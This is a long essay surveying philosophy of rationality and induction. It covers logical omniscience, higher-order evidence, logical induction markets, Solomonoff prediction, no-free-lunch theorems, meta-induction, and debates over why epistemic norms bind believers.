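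Smithies describes a case in which closeness to the ideal is plainly the wrong measure. Someone gives you a list of 50 logical truths and 50 logical falsehoods, too complicated for you to tell apart better than chance. The ideal agent has a credence of 1 in each truth and 0 in each falsehood. You can reasonably have a credence of 0.5 in every statement, for a total squared error of 25 relative to the ideal agent's credences. If you instead guessed, giving 0.9 to the statements you picked as true and 0.1 to the rest, you should expect an error of 41. With extraordinary luck, you would guess them all correctly and have an error of only 1, but you would have reached these nearly ideal credences unreasonably.

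The philosopher Gary Watson gives a similar example from ordinary life. A squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally he would shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that he may hit the man with his racquet if he walks over, so he had better leave the court at once. Leaving looks less like the ideal than walking towards his opponent would, but it is the best thing he can safely do.

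Smithies concludes that we should measure how close people's reasoning, rather than their credences, comes to the ideal. This gives the right answer about the list, since guessing is bad reasoning however it turns out. But coherence is a property of credences and doesn't rank methods of reasoning, so Smithies needs a separate account of what makes one imperfect method better than another. Thorstad and Hughes are trying to provide one.

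### When certainty would be a mistake

Christensen defended unreachable ideals against the charge that they are irrelevant, but he found a more troubling problem with coherence. Suppose a logician proves a fairly complex theorem and checks the proof several times. She is extremely confident, but she knows she sometimes makes mistakes, and she wouldn't bet her house against a nickel that the proof is correct. Her caution seems wise, yet coherence requires her to be certain of the theorem because it is a logical truth.

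The case becomes more striking if a trusted colleague tells her that someone drugged her coffee. The drug causes errors in reasoning in 99% of people, who notice nothing unusual except sweaty palms, and her palms are sweaty. She is in fact among the immune 1% and her proof is flawless, but it would still be irrational for her to ignore the warning. The ideal is within her reach, since she could easily be certain of the theorem, but reaching it would make her beliefs less rational.

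The doubt also affects her confidence in ordinary claims. If she isn't quite sure that P entails Q, she may reasonably be more confident of P than of "P and Q". But if P does entail Q, the two claims are logically equivalent, so her credences are incoherent again.

Christensen argues that the problem also affects ideal agents, because even a perfect reasoner may not be able to know that it is perfect. Its reliability is an ordinary fact about the world, and a spotless record up to today can't rule out an error tomorrow. Suppose such an agent is only moderately confident in its ability to recognise theorems, but is certain of each of 10,000 theorems it has accepted. It would have to conclude that it got all 10,000 right, which would take extraordinary luck for a reasoner of moderate ability. It can't use those same theorems as evidence that its ability is excellent, because that would be like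 checking a car's fuel gauge against its own readings.

Christensen concludes that three attractive ideals conflict:

- An agent's beliefs should respect logic, which means being coherent.
- Its beliefs about matters of fact, including its own reliability, should fit its evidence.
- Its beliefs on any subject should reflect how reliable it thinks its reasoning on that subject is.

An ideal agent with misleading evidence about its own reasoning can't satisfy all three. Christensen finds all of them plausible and is willing to accept that our ideals conflict.

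Smithies would keep the first ideal and weaken the third. On his view, logical truths themselves justify believing them, and no evidence about drugs can remove that justification. The warning only prevents ordinary people from making proper use of it, so they should lower their confidence. An ideal logician who received the same warning should conclude that she had probably made an error in her reasoning, but still be certain of the theorem.

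Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, rejects this and gives up the first ideal. He objects that Smithies's ideal logician would have to think, "I probably didn't reach this belief rationally, but it is no doubt true," and so assume for no reason that she got lucky. He also finds it odd to say that ordinary people have the strongest possible justification for a belief they couldn't reasonably hold, even in principle, given their evidence about the drug. Normally, someone who has good evidence for a belief but holds it out of wishful thinking could at least in principle base it on the evidence instead.

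Smithies can reply that the people are at fault, not the justification. This reply is consistent, but it implies that the ideal logician ignores evidence that everyone else should take seriously. Skipper's view avoids this problem, but if even a perfect reasoner may doubt a theorem, the rules of probability no longer describe ideal belief exactly. We then need another account of how uncertain about logic a rational agent may be.

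### Beliefs as prices in a market

Logical induction is the most developed formal account of such uncertainty. Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed it for reasoners who haven't had time to work everything out. The reasoner's degrees of belief are treated as prices. Every mathematical claim has a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents stands for a credence of 10%. Each day the reasoner publishes new prices and must buy or sell shares at those prices, while a slow but reliable procedure keeps producing proofs.

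A trader is a rule that looks at the prices so far and places orders. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. We value a trader's holdings on a given day under every labelling of claims as true or false that the proofs published by then haven't ruled out. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all these labellings, the net value of its trades has a lower limit but no upper limit. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market, and they call a reasoner that meets this requirement a logical inductor.

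Suppose the price of "17 × 23 = 391" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 by then and can never lose more than that. Every later share brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, so the trader's gains have no limit and the reasoner fails the test.

A relaxed version of the ban on Dutch books assumes that the bookmaker has limited computing power and allows the reasoner to lose some money, as long as its losses to any one bookmaker don't grow without limit.

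Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the requirement. Their program lists all the efficiently computable traders and gives each one a range of budgets. It merges them into a combined trader, in which the *k*th trader with a budget of *b* dollars has a weight of 1/2^(*k*+*b*). The weights shrink so fast that the combined trader can never lose more than $2 in total, yet if any trader could exploit the market, the combined one could too. Each day the program looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain very little at most.

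Such prices might not exist if traders could change their orders abruptly. Consider a claim that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If every trader bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more, there would be no price at which they neither bought nor sold. So each trader's orders have to change smoothly as prices change, which guarantees that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another will do neither at some price in between.

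### What happens in the long run

The guarantees hold because a trader could profit if they failed. If the price of a claim kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at the bottom and sell at the top forever. So every price eventually settles. The settled prices obey the rules of probability, with provable claims at $1 and refutable claims at $0, so a logical inductor is coherent in the limit.

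The reasoner's prices also improve long before it has the proofs. Suppose it prices a series of claims, each that a particular digit of pi is a 7, and the positions grow so fast that nobody can calculate the *n*th digit by day *n*. If one digit in ten is a 7, shares in these claims are worth 10 cents on average. If the reasoner keeps pricing them at 6 cents, a trader can buy them for an average profit of 4 cents each, holding only a few unresolved shares at a time to limit the risk. If the price stays at 15 cents, a trader can profit by selling. The reasoner's price for the *n*th claim on day *n* must therefore approach 10 cents, assuming that no efficient method can pick out the 7s in advance. If one existed, traders would use it, and the prices would come to reflect it.

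The prices of the ten possible values must also, over time, add up to about $1, since a trader could otherwise profit by buying or selling one share of each. Prices that don't add up correspond to a kind of incoherence that people can detect without knowing the digit. A logical inductor eventually avoids this incoherence while remaining uncertain which value is correct.

A logical inductor also learns patterns in what is provable. Suppose a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs. The only way to confirm it for a given input is to run the program, which takes longer for each successive input. As *n* grows, the inductor's confidence on day *n* that the *n*th output will be 0, 1 or 2 must approach certainty, even if the program won't produce that output until centuries later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy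 coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them.

### Why it gives little guidance today

All of these results concern what happens eventually. The test is about gains over unlimited time, so changing the prices on a finite number of days can't affect whether a reasoner passes it. A logical inductor could spend its first million days giving 99% credence to every possible value of the digit. The requirement counts strongly against holding such beliefs forever, but it doesn't count against holding them today.

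We also can't calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose a formula gave, for any provable claim and any level of confidence, a day after which a logical inductor's confidence in the claim would stay above that level. We could then test any claim by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a level that the inductor's confidence fell below after the day the formula gave. One of the searches would always succeed, because a logical inductor never becomes fully certain of a claim that can't be proved. The formula would therefore let us tell which claims are provable, and logicians have shown that no method can do this.

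It can even be hard to tell from a record of predictions whether a reasoner is doing well. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims that come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in each group are either all true or all false, depending on whether some distant digit of pi is even. The sensible credence in each claim is 50%. But if a group of a billion claims turns out to be true, the reasoner will have given 50% to a billion true claims in a row.

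Garrabrant and colleagues say they don't intend logical inductors for practical use. Their program is extremely slow, and it doesn't choose which questions to think about. Thorstad considers that choice a large part of what makes limited reasoners rational. Whether a person "can" meet the requirement again depends on what we hold fixed. A computer with unlimited time and memory could run the program, but nobody could run it in their head. Logical induction is therefore still an ideal, although it allows for unfinished calculations.

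Logical induction doesn't allow for mistaken proofs. The procedure that supplies a logical inductor with theorems never makes an error, so the inductor doesn't need to ask whether a proof is valid. Christensen's logician, however, needs to know how far to trust a calculation she has already finished.

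## Whether any single learning rule can succeed on every problem

Beyond shared rules of probability, some philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a single method that could learn any pattern in any subject. There are proofs that such a method is impossible, even for a computer with unlimited time and memory.

In many of these results, a reasoner watches a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each bit before seeing it. The sequence might record whether a machine breaks down each day. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that we can put any inductive problem in this form. For example, to learn which mushrooms are poisonous, we could list each known mushroom's description followed by its class (poisonous or not), then add a new mushroom's description and predict the next item.

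### Mixing many predictors

A predictor is a rule that takes the bits so far and gives a probability for the next one. If we have many predictors and don't know which to trust, we can give each one a starting weight and use the weighted average of their probabilities as our prediction. After each bit, we update the weights by Bayes' rule, treating the predictors as hypotheses and the weights as degrees of belief.

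We can measure how well a predictor does by giving it a penalty of −log₂ *p* bits whenever it gives probability *p* to the outcome that occurs. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and zero for certainty in the right outcome. A predictor's penalties add up to −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the probability it gave to the whole sequence.

The mixture's probability for the sequence is the sum of every predictor's *P* multiplied by its starting weight. This sum can't be smaller than any one of its terms, so for a predictor with starting weight *w*, the mixture's probability is at least *w* × *P*. Taking logarithms gives

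mixture's total penalty ≤ predictor's total penalty − log₂ *w*

*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) states the same guarantee in terms of probabilities: the mixture assigns the outcomes at least *w* times the probability that the best predictor does, where *w* is that predictor's weight. The mixture's extra loss is often called regret. For a predictor with a weight of 1/1024, regret never exceeds 10 bits, however long the sequence. If the predictor loses 300 bits over the first 1,000 outcomes, the mixture loses at most 310, and if the predictor loses 300,000 bits over a million outcomes, the mixture loses at most 300,010.

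Suppose a sequence repeats some block of ten bits forever. There are 1,024 possible blocks, so we mix 1,024 predictors with equal weight, each assigning probability 1 to a different block. Half of them predict that the first bit will be 1, so the mixture gives that a probability of 1/2 and loses 1 bit. The outcome eliminates the half that were wrong. The same happens with each of the next nine bits, until only the correct predictor is left. By then the mixture has lost exactly 10 bits, and it loses nothing afterward.

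The proof assumes nothing about where the sequence comes from, but it guarantees the mixture's performance only relative to the predictors in it. If they all do badly, the mixture may too. A universal method would need a mixture that contains every predictor worth including.

### Carnap's programme and Putnam's argument

Carnap hoped to create an inductive logic that would state how strongly any body of evidence supports any hypothesis. In 1952 he described a family of rules for cases like ours. If *s* of the first *n* bits are 1s, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

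(*s* + λ/2) / (*n* + λ)

The constant λ controls how slowly the rule responds to evidence. Setting λ to 2 gives Ada's predictions about the coin. These rules learn frequencies well, but they ignore the order of the bits, so they never learn that 010101... alternates.

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam set two conditions for a universal inductive method and proved that no method meets both. The method should eventually detect every computable pattern, meaning every sequence that some computer program could generate. It should also be computable itself, so that a program could work out its predictions.

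Take any computable predictor. We can write a program that runs it, finds a next bit to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less, and prints that bit. The program then adds the bit to the sequence and repeats the process forever. With λ set to 2, Carnap's rule gives:

| Bits so far | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Bit the program prints |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
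| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The result is the alternating sequence. Carnap's rule loses at least 1 bit on every outcome, while a predictor that expects alternation loses nothing. For other predictors the sequence may look much more complicated, but it is always computable, because a program prints it. (If we can calculate the probabilities only approximately, the program can print a bit whose probability is certainly below 0.6, and the argument still works.)

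We could add the alternating predictor to a mixture that includes Carnap's rule. The larger mixture would learn to predict the alternating sequence, but if it is computable, the same construction gives a new sequence on which it fails.

Putnam's argument shows that no program can avoid this by computing a mixture of all computable predictors. Such a mixture does exist mathematically. If we number the predictors and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the regret bound guarantees that the mixture does nearly as well as any of them. But some programs run forever without giving an answer, and no general method can tell which, so no program can list exactly those that always make a prediction.

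### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed several universal methods of prediction. Leonid Levin later made one of them rigorous. His version includes programs that get stuck, which avoids the problem of listing predictors. Suppose we feed random bits, such as coin tosses, into a universal computer, which can run any program. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence is the probability that the computer's output begins with it. A particular program of *k* bits turns up with probability 2^(−*k*), so a program 10 bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. After ten 0s, the method will usually favour another 0, because a program that prints 0 forever is usually shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s.

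Some programs print ten 0s and then nothing, so the probabilities of ten 0s followed by a 0 and of ten 0s followed by a 1 add up to less than the probability of ten 0s. Mathematicians call a function with gaps like this a semi-measure. We can't calculate these probabilities exactly, but we can approach them from below by running all the programs a few steps at a time and adding 2^(−*k*) whenever one prints the sequence. The total rises towards the right value, but we never know how close it is. Solomonoff's mixture belongs to the class of semi-measures that it mixes, so at this level Putnam's argument no longer excludes it.

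To make a prediction, we must divide one of these values by another. Both estimates keep rising, so their ratio can move up or down. Sterkenburg proves that we can't approach the predictions from below. If we could, a program could print 1s until it confirmed that the predictor gave the next 1 a probability above 1/2, then print a 0 and start again. A predictor that learns every computable pattern must eventually pass that threshold during each run of 1s, so it would give infinitely many of the program's 0s a probability below 1/2. But the program's output is itself a computable pattern, so the predictor should have learned it. At best, we can compute estimates that converge to the right prediction, without being able to tell how close they are at any point.

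The predictor also depends on which universal computer we choose. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones, on which the program for ten 0s followed by 1s is shorter than the program for all 0s. This is a version of the puzzle about green and grue emeralds. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so their predictors' total penalties differ by at most a fixed number of bits. But that number can be as large as we like. If it is 1,000, the guarantee is useless for the first 1,000 outcomes, because answering 1/2 every time would bring a total penalty of only 1,000 bits.

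Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that, by the theorem on merging of opinion, predictors based on different machines almost certainly converge in the long run. They also say that we can approximate an uncomputable predictor, for example by limiting how long each program runs. Neth argues that these replies can't be used together. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will converge. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have shown that, in such cases, one of them must give nonzero probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement. We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but we would then be assuming more about the world than that it is computable, which the method was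 meant to avoid.

Neth doubts that any physical reasoner can have an uncomputable prior, which counts against the reply that this prior is the reasoner's real one and the approximations are only tools for reporting it. Solomonoff himself called his method "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems", which resembles Carr's defence of ideals that nobody can reach. But people usually hope that an approximation will keep some of what makes the ideal good. Sterkenburg points out that every computable approximation loses the ability to learn all computable patterns, and that any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and time limit. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out very little.

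### Adding the language of arithmetic

Scientists also reason about general laws and mathematical relations, which need a richer language than a string of bits. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) ask whether we can assign usable probabilities to every statement in a language that includes arithmetic.

Mercier and colleagues start with a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, which gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and applies the usual rules of probability to everything else. They show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. If one did, it could be used to pick out exactly the true statements of arithmetic, since those are the ones with probability 1, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this. Being undefinable in arithmetic is much worse than being uncomputable. Arithmetic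 can define which programs eventually stop, for example, even though no program can work this out in every case.

Requiring certainty only about what is provable from the standard axioms of arithmetic doesn't help if we keep another natural rule, Gaifman's condition. Under this rule, the probability that every number has some property is the limit of the probability that the first *n* numbers all have it. Take the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We can check each case by calculation, so each true case gets probability 1. If all the cases are true, the limit is 1, and the reasoner must be certain of the general claim whether or not anyone can prove it. Mercier and colleagues extend this reasoning to every statement of arithmetic, so Tarski's theorem applies again.

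Gaifman and Snir suggested that it is enough to define the probabilities of simple empirical statements, since these fix all the rest. Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the mathematics that made the language useful. They instead drop Gaifman's condition and keep only the requirement about provable statements. Suitable probabilities then exist. To construct them, we go through all the statements in order, accepting each one if it is consistent with the axioms and the statements already accepted, and accepting its negation if not. Doing this from several starting assumptions and mixing the results gives probabilities between 0 and 1. A program can provisionally accept each statement and correct itself when it finds a contradiction, so its answer for each statement eventually stops changing.

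Even these probabilities aren't computable, and neither are any others that meet the requirement. If a program could compute them, we could use it to build a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic by accepting statements one at a time and always keeping the probability of the whole collection above zero. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a theory, so faster computers wouldn't make logical omniscience possible. A logical inductor avoids this result because its beliefs on any particular day don't have to be coherent. Mercier and colleagues suggest avoiding it by requiring only that someone who has learned A, and learned that A implies B, be certain of B.

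### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published what are now called no-free-lunch theorems, which seem to leave all learning methods equally unjustified. Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, describes Wolpert's theorem as a more radical version of Hume's scepticism about induction.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the idea with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty (T) or not (N) on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. Suppose one person expects each bowl to be like the previous day's, another expects it to be the opposite, and both guess "tasty" on the first day.

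| What happens | Mistakes if we expect the same as yesterday | Mistakes if we expect the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history. The same is true of all 128 possible methods, so if every history is equally likely, each method will be wrong half the time on average. Wolpert's original theorem is a similar result about classifying cases that the learner hasn't yet seen.

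But treating every history as equally likely means assuming that the past is no evidence about the future. After two tasty bowls, TTT and TTN are still equally probable. Carnap rejected this way of counting cases in the example of the ravens. All methods do equally well under this assumption because it leaves nothing to learn.

Wolpert accepts that some methods work better than others in practice, but asks what could justify preferring them without assumptions about the world. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he also stresses that the theorems aren't only about a uniform prior, since there are, loosely speaking, "as many priors" that favour one method over another as the reverse. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the same problem arises for priors, because counting them again treats them all alike. They think Wolpert has to justify that assumption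 before his critics have to justify a different one.

Rathmanner and Hutter call the assumption of equal likelihood "misguided", since the world is obviously full of structure. This is a good reason for people who already learn from experience, but it won't persuade someone who asks why past structure should continue.

A weaker result doesn't need the assumption. Any method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another such method does well. Putnam's argument is an example. Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) proves two versions for computable methods of prediction. First, for every method, another succeeds wherever it does and in some further cases, so some methods are better than others but none is best. Second, every method has an "evil twin", which never succeeds in the same situations as the original.

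### Doing as well as the best available method

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody could prove induction will succeed. He argued instead that if any method of prediction succeeds, induction will too. Critics replied that in a chaotic world a clairvoyant might predict everything correctly while induction failed. Reichenbach answered that an inductive reasoner would notice the clairvoyant's record and start to rely on the clairvoyant's predictions, but he didn't show how to do this in general.

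*In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) claims to have filled this gap with meta-induction, which applies induction to methods instead of events. A meta-inductivist uses the track records of all the available methods to make a prediction. Copying whichever method has done best so far isn't safe. If two forecasters each do badly whenever the meta-inductivist copies them, and well otherwise, the meta-inductivist may be wrong every time while both of them are often right. Schurz instead takes a weighted average of the methods' predictions, giving more weight to methods that have done better than the meta-inductivist so far.

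With *m* methods and *n* predictions scored from 0 to 1, the average score of Schurz's method falls short of the best method's by at most 1.77 × √(ln *m* / *n*). For ten methods, this is about 0.085 after 1,000 predictions and 0.0085 after 100,000. As with the mixture of predictors, the guarantee holds for every possible sequence. However, it requires that the penalty for an average of several predictions never exceed the average of their penalties. When only yes-or-no answers are possible, Schurz needs a group of meta-inductivists whose answers together match the average as closely as possible.

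Schurz's guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over all sequences of bits, meta-induction does no better than any other method when each prediction is penalized by its distance from the outcome. It does slightly worse than a rival on many sequences and much better on a few, and the differences cancel out. The guarantee is valuable because it limits the shortfall without assuming how likely any sequence is.

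Putnam's argument still applies to meta-induction, because if the method is computable, we can construct a sequence on which it does no better than guessing. Schurz's theorem then implies that no method in its pool can do much better than guessing on that sequence. Some program outside the pool predicts the sequence perfectly, but Schurz answers that a method we have no access to is irrelevant to what we should do now. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, objects that people keep inventing new methods, so the argument needs a form of optimality that allows for an expanding pool. Schurz has a theorem for expanding pools in which the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially.

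Even so, the theorem justifies only meta-induction. To justify ordinary induction, Schurz adds that scientific methods have been more successful than prophecy or guesswork, so a meta-inductivist should continue to favour them. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, accepts the theorem but rejects this second step. We would first need to say which methods count as inductive. And for any successful method, there is another that has made the same predictions until now but will make different ones from tomorrow. Their records are identical, so meta-induction can't favour the ordinary method. If these were the only two methods available and had equal weights, the meta-inductivist's prediction for tomorrow would be halfway between theirs.

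Meta-induction would soon identify which of the two was right, and Schurz's guarantee would still hold. But Hume asked what to expect before tomorrow's evidence arrives, and on that question past success doesn't favor either method. Schurz also accepts that meta-induction needs competent methods to draw on if it is to succeed, and he recommends using it alongside them.

### General rules and particular assumptions

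Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that the no-free-lunch debate has misdescribed many learning methods. A rule that draws conclusions from data alone must have its assumptions built in. But many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses chosen by the user. For example, a scientist might fit a straight line to some measurements by choosing the one with the smallest errors. With enough data from a stable source, this line will probably predict new measurements almost as well as any straight line could. Choosing the line with the largest errors has no such guarantee. We can therefore justify choosing the line with the smallest errors without assuming that the true relationship is a straight line, although if it isn't, even the best line may predict badly.

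Bayes' rule works in a similar way, with the prior as the extra input. Putnam's argument shows that no computable prior suits every problem, but it doesn't show that each subject needs its own rule for combining priors with evidence. Caticha calls only the rules universal. These results support Norton's claim that successful learning depends on particular facts, but not his further claim that some subjects require a logic without probabilities.

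The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that there is a single correct prior for every reasoner. If a program can compute that prior, a reasoner who uses it will never learn to predict a certain sequence that another program predicts perfectly. A defender of this idea could say that the correct prior is uncomputable, but then no computer could follow it exactly, even with unlimited time.

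## Where the standard gets its authority and whom it binds

A rule can be clear and consistent without giving anyone a reason to obey it. A dinner guest who uses the wrong fork breaks a rule of etiquette, but she may have had no real reason to follow it. In *Respect for Truth and the Normativity of Epistemic Rationality*, Sylvan asks whether rational belief is only a standard of this sort. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a man whose glass appears to contain gin and tonic but actually contains petrol. The man would be rational to drink, although he has strong reason not to. Sylvan sees a similar problem for belief, because rationality can require someone in misleading circumstances to abandon a reliable method. This raises the question of why it matters whether people are rational.

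Who has to meet the standard depends on where its authority comes from. If the rules are tools, they apply to people who have a use for them, but if they come from the nature of belief, they apply to anything that has beliefs.

### Rules as tools

Caticha holds that people should follow his rules of inference because they are useful. He also defines true statements as those that ideally rational agents would accept under ideal conditions, and says that calling an idea true is a compliment we give it when it works. He therefore can't use the obvious defence of rationality, that rational beliefs tend to be true, because on his definition this comes close to saying that rational beliefs are the ones rational agents would hold. He has to appeal to prediction, explanation and control instead.

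Even if people designed the rules of probability, Caticha doesn't think this makes everything a matter of opinion. People invented the concept of a chair for their own purposes, but someone who takes a table for a chair is still wrong. Similarly, whether someone's credences obey the rules of probability is a matter of fact. This explains how a person can break the rules, but not why she should adopt them. Caticha wants rules that anyone could use on any subject, but his claim about when humans ought to meet the standard is narrower. He says they ought to do so "at least when discussing scientific matters". Someone who doesn't share the purpose the rules were designed for has no reason to adopt them, even if they work on every subject.

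### Evidence about things nobody cares about

Instrumentalists think that people ought to believe what their evidence supports because doing so serves their goals. This view has the advantage of needing no special source of obligation, since accurate beliefs help with nearly everything people do. In 2003 Thomas Kelly, whose criticism of Norton came up earlier, raised the best-known objection to it, which is that evidence can give people reason to believe something even when believing it doesn't serve their goals. Hannon and Woodard illustrate the objection in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*. Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and plans to watch it tonight, but a colleague blurts out that his favourite character dies. Max didn't want to know this, but he now has good evidence for it and would be irrational to ignore that evidence.

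Kelly also mentions facts that don't interest him at all, such as whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed. Evidence that Russell was right-handed would still give Kelly a reason to believe it. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a course handout, considers the reply that everyone wants the truth about everything but sometimes wants other things more. This might explain Max's case, but Kelly has no competing goal that would explain his indifference to which hand Russell used.

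The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued that people have a reason to care about truth whatever else they want, because true beliefs help them get it. Hannon and Woodard answer that this doesn't cover every belief. Someone who decides, without counting, that Central Park has 1,765,920 blades of grass has formed a belief badly, but the mistake will probably never keep him from getting anything he wants. An instrumentalist could reply that following the evidence is a good general policy. But a hiker who knows that a usually reliable map is wrong about this valley has no reason to follow it here.

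Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, gives up the claim that the norms of belief apply always and everywhere. He compares following them with being healthy, which helps people achieve so many goals that we can nearly always treat it as good. Health is good for people even if they don't consciously aim at it, just as a child who wants to win at chess ought to castle even if she has never heard of castling. Following the evidence on trivial matters also keeps up a habit that people need when the stakes are high. This plausibly explains why the norms seem universal. But if Max could ignore his colleague until tonight without setting back any of his goals, Willoughby may have to say that Max has no reason to believe him.

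Hannon and Woodard also explain the norms by their usefulness, but to a community's goals. People rely on what others tell them, and shared rules for forming beliefs make testimony more trustworthy. On their view, these rules bind Max even when they don't benefit him. This resembles Carr's explanation of why communities need shared standards of inference. Hannon and Woodard's account works less well for a castaway who will never speak to anyone again, and who still seems irrational if he ignores his evidence. A community might also benefit from a shared mistake, such as an exaggerated belief in its members' honesty, but we wouldn't usually call that belief rational just because it was useful.

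### Trading one false belief for many true ones

Other philosophers evaluate beliefs by a goal that doesn't depend on what Max or anyone else wants. They hold that true beliefs are good and false ones bad, and that people should believe whatever promotes this good. Eder (2020), in *No commitment to the truth*, argues that such an appeal to goals shows only that we may believe what is rational, not that we ought to.

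Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, objects that this approach permits bad trade-offs. In one example, an atheist scientist needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. The scientist is a terrible liar and can get the money only by really believing in God. The grant would let the scientist make many discoveries and correct many errors, so believing in God would produce far more true beliefs than false ones. But it would not be a rational response to the scientist's evidence.

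We could try to exclude such trades by counting only the beliefs a person holds at the same moment. Berker sees no good reason for this restriction, and it doesn't exclude every trade. Suppose a woman believes three equally plausible claims, then learns that exactly one is false but can't tell which. If she keeps believing all three, she has two true beliefs and one false one, whereas if she suspends judgment on all three, she has no beliefs to count. Counting true beliefs against false ones therefore favours keeping all three, even though she knows that one is false.

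Degrees of belief avoid this result. If we measure inaccuracy by squared error, certainty in all three claims has a penalty of 1, while a credence of 2/3 in each has a penalty of 0.67. But the accuracy argument for coherence also involves a kind of trade. The agent who had a credence of 0.6 that the pump would fail and 0.6 that it wouldn't did better by lowering both to 0.5. If the pump fails, this raises her error about failure from 0.16 to 0.25. Her total error falls only because her error about the pump not failing drops from 0.36 to 0.25.

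Berker thinks we should never sacrifice accuracy about one proposition for accuracy about others. If this applies without exception, defenders of the accuracy argument need to explain why they may add together the errors in different beliefs. They can reply that the incoherent person's two beliefs are about the same question, so she isn't sacrificing accuracy about one subject for accuracy about another. This seems right, because incoherence arises only among logically related claims, whereas the scientist's belief about God has nothing to do with the discoveries.

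In *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology*, Wrenn answers Berker by evaluating beliefs according to the process that produced them rather than their effects. If the scientist goes to rousing church services because she knows she tends to believe whatever she hears often enough, her belief comes from an unreliable process and is unjustified. If her need for money instead leads her to re-examine the arguments fairly, and they convince her, her belief may be justified.

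This handles the grant, but Wrenn discusses a harder case. Whenever Debbie wonders whether a number is prime, she comes to believe that it isn't, and she also forms 99 true beliefs about other numbers. At least 99% of the resulting beliefs are true, but her answer to the original question is the same whatever the number is. Wrenn suggests that we measure a process's reliability only over the questions it is meant to answer.

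Even if this works, it doesn't explain why someone indifferent to truth should care about the evaluation. Wrenn compares such theories to chess strategy, which takes checkmate as the goal and ranks moves by how well they promote it. We have to look outside chess to learn why checkmate is worth pursuing. The philosopher Stephen Grimm points out that when we call a belief irrational, we seem to be criticising the believer, not just grading a performance.

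### Whether belief itself aims at truth

Perhaps truth is a goal of belief itself, so nobody needs to choose it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts belief with imagination. It doesn't matter if I falsely imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, but if I believe it, my belief is defective because it is false. On the constitutive view, this standard is part of what makes a state a belief, so it binds every believer, including Max and anyone else who would prefer not to know the truth.

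Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, argues against the view that a norm defines belief. She finds it more appealing to think of belief as a natural state of the mind, as boiling is of a liquid. A serve in tennis is different, because the rules that help define it belong to a practice people created. She argues that defining belief by a norm draws the line between beliefs and other states in the wrong place, and that the resulting norm wrongly condemns some beliefs and wrongly allows others. She still accepts that there are strong norms of belief that nobody can opt out of, but denies that they come from the nature of the mind.

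Kelly has a simpler objection. The function of a heart is to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that everyone with a heart has the goal of pumping blood. Similarly, a belief could have the function of being true without giving the believer the goal of believing truths. Evidence can also give someone a reason to believe a claim before she has formed any belief about it, so she doesn't yet have a belief whose nature could bind her.

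Truth is also too simple a standard to explain the rest of rationality. A gambler who feels certain that the next number will be red, and turns out to be right, has a true belief, so we need a further argument to explain why he should have followed his evidence.

### Reasons that don't depend on aims

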